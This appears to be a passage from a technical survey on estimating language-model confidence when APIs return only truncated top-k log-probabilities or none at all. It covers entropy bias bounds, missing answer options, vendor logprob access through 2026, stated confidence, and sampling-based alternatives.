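Unseen tokens contribute the most when the missing probability is spread evenly among them, so the same formula gives an upper bound of ε log₂(N / ε) for N unseen tokens. With 100,000 unseen tokens, the 95% and 99.7% coverage figures allow an average loss of up to 1.05 and 0.07 bits per position, respectively. Real tails are far from even, so actual losses should be smaller.

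Moslonka and colleagues use a tighter version of this bound. They sampled only from the 50 most likely tokens, so with 15 candidates visible, at most 35 others could be chosen. A missing mass of 5% then accounts for at most 0.47 bits of entropy. However, this bound applies to the entropy of the restricted distribution. The log-probabilities they used came from the model's raw output, which also assigns some probability to the rest of the vocabulary.

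Researchers have calculated entropy from an incomplete list in three ways:

- **Raw partial sum.** Moslonka and colleagues add up −p log₂ p for the listed tokens and ignore the rest. The result is always too low, because every omitted term is positive.
- **One bucket.** *Entropy Heat-Mapping* (2025), which looks for errors in GPT-4o's transcriptions of scanned text, adds a term for the missing mass as if it belonged to a single token. This is also too low unless only one token is missing, but it is never lower than the partial sum.
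- **Renormalized list.** Shapiro and colleagues divide each listed probability by 1 − ε, so that the list adds up to 1, and take the entropy of the result.

The error of the renormalized list is harder to see. Meng, Zhao and Run (2026), in *AdaKP*, a method for choosing hints during a model's mathematics training, split the full entropy H exactly:

H = H₂(ε) + (1 − ε) × H_list + ε × H_tail

H₂(ε) is the entropy of a yes-or-no choice with probabilities ε and 1 − ε, here the choice between a listed token and an unlisted one. H_list and H_tail are the entropies of the two groups after rescaling each to add up to 1. Subtracting H_list from both sides gives the error:

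H − H_list = H₂(ε) + ε × (H_tail − H_list)

This is at most H₂(ε) + ε log₂ V, where V is the vocabulary size. With 5% of the probability missing (ε = 0.05) and a vocabulary of 150,000, the bound is 0.29 + 0.86 = 1.15 bits.

The renormalized entropy of a true top-k list is never higher than the entropy of the full distribution. Renormalizing removes the unlikely tokens and raises the shares of the likely ones, which concentrates the distribution and can only lower its entropy. *logprobe*'s documentation correctly calls the renormalized entropy a lower bound. Meng and colleagues prove that it cannot be too high if ε is at most 1/k, but they say it can be too high otherwise, for example when the listed tokens are about equally likely and a single unlisted token has a large probability. That token would have been on the list, since a top-k list contains the most likely tokens.

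Renormalizing can overstate the entropy if the tokens kept are not the most probable ones. Suppose a model gives 0.90 to "The" and 0.025 to each of the letters A, B, C and D. The entropy of the whole distribution is 0.67 bits, but keeping only the letters and renormalizing gives 2 bits.

The five-token greeting example shows how much the methods can differ. The minimum in the fourth row follows from the same reasoning as PRO, the score based on the most probable answers. No unlisted token can be more probable than "Good", the last one listed, so the missing 0.203 of probability must be spread over at least 25 tokens.

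| Calculation | Entropy (bits) |
|---|---|
| Renormalized list | 1.10 |
| Raw partial sum | 1.14 |
| One bucket | 1.60 |
| Minimum, given that no unseen token exceeds 0.008 | 2.54 |
| Maximum, with 100,000 unseen tokens | 4.98 |

The true value lies between 2.54 and 4.98 bits, so all three common methods are far too low here.

The order of the first two rows can also be reversed. For GPT-4o mini's creative writing, the partial sum averaged 1.345 bits and the renormalized value 1.361. *logprobe* reports the difference of 0.016 bits as "entropy bias", but both numbers are underestimates, so their difference doesn't show how far either is from the true entropy. With 1.15% of the probability missing and a vocabulary of about 200,000 tokens, the partial sum could be too low by up to 0.28 bits.

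### Does truncated entropy still rank answers?

An entropy that is too low everywhere can still rank answers correctly. Truncation also has little effect at confident positions. If the most likely token has a probability of 0.99, at most 0.01 can be missing. The list loses a lot of probability only at positions where the visible probabilities are usually already spread out.

A short list can still reverse the order of two positions, as in the earlier example where the written token has a probability of 0.5 at both. At one position, a single other token has the remaining 0.5, and at the other, fifty tokens have 0.01 each.

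| Calculation (bits) | One rival | Fifty rivals |
|---|---|---|
| Full entropy | 1.00 | 3.82 |
| Partial sum, k = 20 | 1.00 | 1.76 |
| Partial sum, k = 5 | 1.00 | 0.77 |
| One bucket, k = 5 | 1.00 | 1.28 |

With 20 tokens, the difference between the two positions shrinks, but they are still ranked correctly. With five, the position with fifty alternatives appears more certain. Adding the bucket takes almost no computation and restores the correct order in this case.

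In practice, 20 tokens seem to be enough for ranking. *Entropy Sentinel* (2026) predicts a model's accuracy from summaries of its token entropy, such as the average and the maximum. Recalculating these summaries from the full vocabulary for Phi-3.5-mini typically changed their AUROC by only about 0.002.

Results from the weighted EPR detector suggest that fewer than ten candidate tokens may be too few. HALT, which uses the individual log-probabilities as well as entropy, had an average macro-F1 of 0.546 with one candidate, 0.556 with five, 0.604 with ten and 0.630 with 20. The last ten candidates add very little probability mass, so if the gain from including them is real, it comes from how these unlikely candidates compare with each other.

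Meng and colleagues note that their bound on the error is larger than the typical entropy differences between the hints they compare, so it does not guarantee that the hints are ranked correctly. They therefore tested the ranking by experiment. Entropy from the top 20 tokens had a rank correlation of 0.68 with the hints' measured effect on accuracy, compared with 0.41 for a score that used only the most likely token's log-probability. They had no full-vocabulary version for comparison, so the experiment tests the whole scoring method and cannot isolate the effect of using only 20 tokens.

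The absolute entropy values depend on k. A threshold chosen with k = 20 will be too high for entropies calculated with k = 5, and a detector that converts entropy into a probability of error must use the same k as in training.

### Cutting complete lists short

Sneiderman's April 2026 post, *What Your LLM API Isn't Telling You About Token Probabilities*, describes a paper, then in preparation, that tests the effect of truncation. Sneiderman ran four models with vLLM and requested about 99,000 log-probabilities per position, which covers most of a typical vocabulary. Sneiderman then cut these lists to various lengths, from one token to 10,000, and recalculated the expected calibration error (ECE) on multiple-choice questions for each length.

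The expected calibration error (ECE) did not change from k = 5 upward. The questions had four options, and the model was unlikely to begin its answer with anything but a letter, so the top five tokens already held nearly all the relevant probability. At k = 1, the only listed option gets a renormalized confidence of 1 on every question, so the ECE equals the error rate.

A small or noisy experiment can miss a real effect, so finding no significant difference wouldn't prove that truncation is harmless. Sneiderman therefore used an equivalence test, with 0.02 in ECE as the largest acceptable difference. All four models passed both of its one-sided tests, one for whether the true difference is above −0.02 and the other for whether it is below +0.02.

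*When Top-k Truncation Is Not the Bottleneck*, which appears to be the finished paper, reports that truncation changes ECE by at most 0.00006. It explains that the change is so small because truncation can alter an option's renormalized confidence only when answer options are missing from the list. Other missing tokens have no effect, because renormalizing divides by the total probability of the options alone.

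Sneiderman also collected 140 open-ended completions with 1,000 log-probabilities per position. The missing mass was about 100 times as large as for multiple-choice answers at every k, and at k = 20 it exceeded 1% for about one token in five. This is a reason to distrust exact entropy values for free text, but Sneiderman did not test whether the missing mass makes entropy worse at separating right answers from wrong ones.

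For answers of several tokens, the choice of formula mattered much more than truncation. Sneiderman compared the geometric mean, arithmetic mean, lowest token probability, sequence likelihood and first-token probability. The difference in ECE between the best and worst formulas was 0.15 to 0.29, depending on the model. Ma and colleagues found similar differences in ECE on mathematics when they counted different tokens of the same response.

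Differences between models were even larger. Across 11 models on 167 multiple-choice questions, the ECE ranged from 0.066 for Qwen3-235B to 0.564 for Gemma-3n-E4B. On the harder science questions of GPQA Diamond, Llama 3.3 70B had an average confidence of 91% and an accuracy of 39%. Having the complete list of log-probabilities would not correct overconfidence this large.

### When an option is missing from the list

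Answer options are missing from top-k lists more often than Sneiderman's results might suggest. In *What Single-Prompt Accuracy Misses*, Karmakar and Chatterjee (2026) requested the 200 most likely tokens from small open models. The lists contained every option letter for only 78.6% of the questions in MMLU-Pro, which has up to ten options per question, and 84.0% in ARC-Challenge. The missing letters had negligible probabilities.

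A caller can handle a missing option in three ways. The simplest is to give it a probability of zero and renormalize over the options that are present. Another is to give it the smallest probability in the list, which is the highest value it could have. The third is to calculate the confidence both ways and report the range. If the listed options add up to s, and m options are missing, the confidence in an option with probability p lies between

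p / (s + m × p_k) and p / s

where p_k is the smallest probability in the list.

The range is usually tiny. If A has 0.90, B has 0.06, C has 0.02, D is missing and the smallest listed value is 0.00001, the confidence in A is 0.918 whether D has 0 or 0.00001. The range is wide when most of the probability is on first tokens other than the answer letters. Suppose A has 0.02, B has 0.01, C and D are missing, and the smallest listed value is 0.005. The confidence in A is then between 0.50 and 0.67. A wide range is a sign that the prompt needs a firmer instruction to answer with a letter.

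In *Moral Susceptibility and Robustness under Persona Role-Play in Large Language Models*, Costa, Alves and Vicente (2025) tested how much the probability assigned to missing tokens matters. They had models play 100 characters and rate 30 moral questions from 0 to 5. For five OpenAI models, they took the probabilities of the six digits from the top-20 list and gave any missing digit the smallest probability returned. They then repeated the calculation with missing digits set to practically zero.

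The two measures were robustness, which is higher when ratings for the same character vary less, and susceptibility, which is higher when ratings differ more between characters. The largest changes were 0.0037 in robustness and 0.00003 in susceptibility, both for GPT-4.1 Nano. For comparison, that model's robustness was 12.28 and its susceptibility 0.723 under repeated sampling at a temperature of 0.1. The scores are averages over 3,000 combinations of character and question, so single answers could have changed more.

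P(True) also changes little when the list is truncated. Gulati and Wunder (2026), in *Auditing the Judge*, had three open models judge solutions to mathematics problems with YES or NO. They recalculated the probability of YES using only the top 20 or top 40 tokens, and assigned 0.5 if neither word was listed. They needed this fallback for at most 7 of 4,883 solutions, and the AUROC changed by less than 0.0001.

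The value assigned to a missing option matters more if one adjusts the temperature afterwards. Suppose "True" has nearly all the probability, "False" is missing, and the smallest listed probability is 0.00001. Before any adjustment, P(True) is 1 if "False" is assigned zero and 0.99999 if it is assigned the smallest listed value. At a temperature of 3.5, which an overconfident model may need, the first figure is still 1 but the second falls to 0.96. Costa and colleagues compared these two rules only at temperatures up to 1.3. Assigning zero also produces an infinite penalty under any measure that takes the logarithm of the right option's probability, if the right option is the missing one.

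Even when a top-k list includes every answer option, some probability goes to tokens that aren't options. This lowers each letter's probability unless one renormalizes over the options, as in He and colleagues' analysis of base models. Karmakar and Chatterjee found that the choice of normalization changed the ECE by 0.149 on average, so researchers who study letter probabilities need to report which normalization they used.

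### Answers the model did not write

Several of the methods in earlier sections score text that the scoring model did not generate. Gekhman and colleagues scored reference answers that a model had never produced, and Tan and colleagues had a base model score the post-trained model's replies. Both needed a probability for every token of the given text, however unlikely. A program such as vLLM can supply these values for an open model, but a service that returns log-probabilities only for tokens it has just generated cannot.

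If the service lets a caller fix the beginning of a reply, the caller can go through a text one token at a time and look for each token in the list. In HALT's data, which Llama 3.1 8B had not written, 2.07% of the tokens were outside the model's 19 most likely. If missing tokens occurred independently at that rate, only 12% of 100-token texts would have none.

The tokens missing from the list are also the ones that affect the score most. Ninety-nine tokens at a probability of 0.9 add a total of −10.4 to the log of the sequence likelihood, while a single token at 0.000001 adds −13.8. If that token is missing and the caller substitutes the smallest listed value, say 0.0001, it adds only −9.2. The result is an upper bound on the likelihood, which makes the model's least likely answers look more likely than they are.

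API users could once recover log-probabilities left out of the top-k list by adding a bias to chosen tokens and reading the altered list. OpenAI stopped this by returning the log-probabilities from before the bias is applied.

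## Services that no longer return log-probabilities

By late 2026, several leading commercial models did not return token log-probabilities, so scores that use them can't be computed for those models. OpenAI still returns them for some models when the caller turns reasoning off. Google introduced them for Gemini in July 2025, but users report that requests for them now fail on Gemini 3 models.

### What callers can get in late 2026

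OpenAI's *Create a model response*, the reference page for its main API, includes a setting for requesting up to 20 of the most likely tokens at each position, up from the limit of 5 that OpenAI gave in December 2023. The page's sample request uses GPT-6.2 Astra, but the settings are for OpenAI's models in general, so the page isn't evidence that this model returns log-probabilities.

According to OpenAI's *Using GPT-6*, developers can request log-probabilities only if they set reasoning effort, which controls how much a model reasons before it answers, to "none". GPT-6 Sol, GPT-6 Luna and GPT-6.1 Terra accept that value, but GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.1 Sol don't. A developer who upgrades from GPT-6 Sol to GPT-6.1 Sol therefore loses log-probabilities.

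GPT-6.2 Astra also rejects "none", according to TrustList's software directory entry *GPT-6.2 Astra*. If OpenAI has kept the same rule, this model returns no log-probabilities either.

| Model | Written token | Alternatives per position | When the model reasons first |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Sol, GPT-6 Luna, GPT-6.1 Terra | Yes, with reasoning off | Up to 20 | No |
| GPT-6 Astra, GPT-6.1 Sol | No | None | No |
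| GPT-6.2 Astra | Probably not | Probably none | Probably not |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | Yes, with interruptions (user reports) | Up to 20 | Not stated |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, Gemini 3.6 Flash | No (user reports) | None | No |
| Open-weight model run with vLLM | Yes | About 99,000 in Sneiderman's tests | Yes, including the reasoning |

In 2025, Anthropic's API had no setting for requesting log-probabilities from Claude. Even with an open-weight model, users may not get log-probabilities if another company runs it for them. For example, Michael, BenShushan and colleagues (2026), in *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models*, could not get usable log-probabilities from DeepSeek, although anyone can download the weights of the two DeepSeek models they tested.

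### How access changed

OpenAI's reasoning models, starting with o1-preview, have not returned log-probabilities, according to a user in the OpenAI forum thread *Logprobs deprecated for gpt-5 models?*. Michael and colleagues also could not get them from o3, a later reasoning model. The person who started the thread had been using log-probabilities to judge answers based on retrieved documents, and lost access to them after switching from GPT-4o to GPT-5 mini. The thread also includes a report that GPT-5-chat, which doesn't reason, didn't return them.

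Some later GPT-5 models returned log-probabilities with reasoning off, but not reliably. In *GPT 5.2 LogProbs support removed?*, a thread from early 2026, one user found that GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2, GPT-5.3-Codex and GPT-5.4 all returned the log-probability of each token the model wrote. GPT-5.1 also returned up to five candidates per position, the most the user tried, but the other three gave a server error for requests of two or more. Pawar and colleagues also got only one candidate per token from GPT-5.4. Another user later successfully requested 20 candidates from GPT-5.4, but the same request failed on GPT-5.4 mini.

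Another user report, *GPT-5.1/5.2*, states that GPT-5.1 returned nine log-probabilities for a plain reply to "Hello!" but an empty list when the reply had to follow a fixed data format. Developers often use such formats for classification, where the wording can't vary and token probabilities are easiest to interpret.

On September 3, 2026, OpenAI's *Changelog* (2026) announced that GPT-6 Astra supports neither log-probabilities nor a custom temperature. OpenAI gave no reason there.

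Google's policy changed several times. According to *Get logprobs at output token level*, users of Gemini 1.5 and 2.0 reported that their requests for log-probabilities were refused, and one reached a daily limit after three requests. Google then officially introduced the feature on Vertex AI, its cloud platform, on July 16, 2025. *Unlock Gemini's reasoning* (Dong, 2025) demonstrates it with Gemini 2.5 Flash, which classifies the sentence "I am not sure if I really like this restaurant a lot." In the sample output, "Neutral" has a log-probability of −0.0214, or a probability of 97.9%, "Positive" has a probability of 0.8%, and "Negative" has 0.4%.

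Dong, who works at Google, suggests sending an answer to a person for review when the two most likely options have similar log-probabilities, or accepting an answer only when its probability is above a threshold such as 90%. The first method requires only a good ranking, but the second also requires good calibration, which Dong doesn't test.

Access remained unreliable after the launch. In *Logprobs is not enabled for Gemini models*, a user reports that a request to Gemini 2.5 Flash worked one day and failed the next with the same code. According to *Were Logprobs disabled for Gemini 3/3.1 in Vertex API?*, preview versions of Gemini 3 Pro and 3.1 Pro returned log-probabilities on Vertex AI until requests suddenly began to fail. One user there says Gemini 2.5 stopped returning them too.

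That interruption to Gemini 2.5 was apparently temporary. In *Missing logprobs support in the newest Gemini models*, J_Kvt reports that log-probabilities worked with Gemini 2.5 Flash but not with Gemini 3.1 Pro or 3.6 Flash, on either Vertex AI or AI Studio, Google's other service for developers. Someone replied that this was "WAI" (working as intended) and that "3.X models" no longer return log-probabilities. The reply gives no reason and doesn't cover Gemini 4.

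### Hidden reasoning and visible log-probabilities

Even if a service returned log-probabilities for a reasoning model's visible reply, they would cover only part of what the model wrote. The log-probability of the whole text has two parts:

ln P(reasoning and reply | question) = ln P(reasoning | question) + ln P(reply | question, reasoning)

The caller would receive only the second part. Microsoft explains in its documentation for OpenAI's reasoning models that the service withholds the reasoning tokens, although the model uses them to produce its answer. In one sample, GPT-5 wrote 2,919 tokens in response to a programming question, and 1,792 of them (61%) were hidden.

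The second part can suggest near certainty when the answer is doubtful. Michael and colleagues give the example of reasoning that ends with "therefore the answer should be: C", after which the model will almost certainly write C, however weak the earlier steps were. Ma and colleagues found the same saturation in the final numbers of mathematics solutions. A caller who can't see the reasoning can't avoid this saturation by averaging over the whole response, and can't calculate DeepConf's scores either.

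The caller may still know how many hidden tokens there were, because Microsoft's samples include that number. In Mallappa's tests of one small model, solution length ranked answers slightly better than DeepConf's overall mean did. A caller with labeled questions could therefore test whether the token count helps with another model.

For some models, the caller can still get log-probabilities by switching reasoning off, but they then apply to an answer that the model gave without working through the problem. That may be acceptable for sorting headlines, but on difficult mathematics the caller would lose the accuracy that reasoning adds.

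### Confidence stated in words

The replacement that takes the least computation is to ask the model how likely its answer is to be right. This adds only a few tokens to the reply and works with any service. In a preregistered study, Michael and colleagues tested 11 models on six sets of questions. On multiple-choice questions, the model wrote a short explanation, chose an option and gave each option a probability. Across all the question sets, average stated confidence was 88% and accuracy was 79%.

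Michael and colleagues compared stated confidence with token probabilities on GPT-4o, Llama 3.1 70B and Llama 3.1 8B. The two had similar ECEs, and stated confidence was often slightly better calibrated. Token probabilities were usually higher than stated confidence. The paper gives exact ECEs for stated confidence but only plots the token results. The last three rows of the table are reasoning models, which were not part of the comparison with token probabilities.

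| Model | True/false trivia (BoolQ) | Science (SciQ) | Reading (SAT) | Logic (LSAT) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.08 | 0.05 | 0.15 | 0.50 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 0.12 | 0.04 | 0.10 | 0.52 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.17 | 0.05 | 0.12 | 0.57 |
| o3 | 0.04 | 0.15 | 0.22 | 0.15 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.15 | 0.03 | 0.07 | 0.01 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0.08 | 0.05 | 0.17 | 0.33 |

A confidence score can match token probabilities and still be poor. On the LSAT questions, GPT-4o was right 36% of the time, but its average stated confidence was 86%. Its expected calibration error (ECE) was 0.50, not much better than the 0.64 it would have had if it had claimed certainty on every question.

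The comparison also used a weak form of token probability. The models wrote their reasoning before answering, so the probability of the answer letter was probably saturated, as Michael and colleagues acknowledge. Their result therefore doesn't show that stated confidence is as good as P(True) or the probability of an answer letter produced without reasoning.

Which of the two is better calibrated probably depends on how hard the questions are. On the SAT reading questions, GPT-4o was right 93% of the time, but its stated confidence averaged only 79%. Higher scores would have been more accurate there, and even a constant score of 1 would have reduced the ECE from 0.15 to 0.07. On the LSAT questions, GPT-4o was overconfident, so higher scores would have made its calibration worse.

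Michael and colleagues call this pattern the hard-easy effect, after a similar finding in people. To study it, they gave models a person's sex and an age the person had already reached. The models guessed the person's age at death and stated how likely the guess was to be within a certain number of years. The researchers calculated the true probability from official US life tables. For a margin of one year, the models' average stated confidence was 34.2% and the true probability was 9.6%. For a margin of 20 years, average confidence was 80.5% and the true probability was 92.0%.

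On these questions, stated confidence had an average correlation of 0.94 with the true probability for the five reasoning models, but only 0.48 for the other six. Some reasoning models may have recalled the life tables. Another model checked the responses for signs of this and found strong evidence in 71% of Gemini 2.5 Pro's and 50% of o3's, but almost none in those of the two Claude reasoning models. The hard-easy effect remained when Michael and colleagues kept only the responses with no such evidence.

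Ranking is harder to assess because the study doesn't report AUROC. Rounding probably limits how well the confidence values rank answers, since a score that only takes multiples of 5% has 21 possible values and many answers tie. In the life-expectancy test, 91.4% of the confidence values from non-reasoning models and 61.1% of those from reasoning models were multiples of 5%, compared with fewer than 1% of the token probabilities.

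### Agreement among repeated answers

When a service doesn't return log-probabilities, users can still estimate confidence by asking the same question several times and counting how often the answers agree. In Zollo and colleagues' tests of reasoning models, an answer's agreement with 100 further answers did much better than its length-normalized probability on both ranking and calibration.

Extra answers add to the cost because each one includes new reasoning. At GPT-6 Sol's launch price of $10 per million output tokens, a 2,919-token response like the one in Microsoft's sample costs about 3 cents, counting its hidden tokens as output. Ten more would cost 29 cents, and 100 more would cost $2.92. At the $40 per million that TrustList lists for GPT-6.2 Astra, 100 more would cost $11.68. A caller could request extra answers only for questions where a mistake would have serious consequences.

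Callers also have less control over sampling than researchers usually do. Kuhn and colleagues found that semantic entropy worked best at a particular temperature, but GPT-6 Astra doesn't accept a custom one. If the model's answers vary too little at the fixed temperature, agreement will be high even for wrong answers, and the caller can't change the temperature to check for this.

### Scores borrowed from another model

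One way to score a finished answer is to show it to a second model that still returns log-probabilities and ask for P(True). The second model doesn't have to repeat the reasoning. The visible part of Microsoft's sample response has 1,127 tokens, which would cost about a hundredth of a cent to read at GPT-6 Luna's launch price of 10 cents per million input tokens. The question and a one-word reply would add to that cost.

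A small model is a cheap grader but may be an inaccurate one. In Kadavath and colleagues' tests, small models were worse graders and large models' answers were harder to grade, so using a small model to grade the strongest model's answers is the least favorable combination.

Another option is to run a small open model on the answer and use its log-probabilities or hidden states. HALT uses the log-probabilities. For reasoning models, hidden states seem the better choice. Zollo and colleagues got rankings close to chance from base models' likelihoods, but useful ones from a classifier trained on a small open model's hidden states. Once trained, the classifier also takes far less compute than repeated sampling, because it needs only one answer per question. DACA, which borrows a base model's confidence, doesn't work here because it still needs the service's own option probabilities.

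Instead of borrowing a score, researchers can have an open-weight model write the answers too, which gives them access to all its probabilities, including those of its reasoning. This can be expensive for a small group. Michael and colleagues spent $942 running their two Llama models for 283 hours on a single high-end GPU, more than 60% of what they spent on all 11 models. Recording the token probabilities slowed the models so much that the team advises anyone repeating the study to leave that part out.
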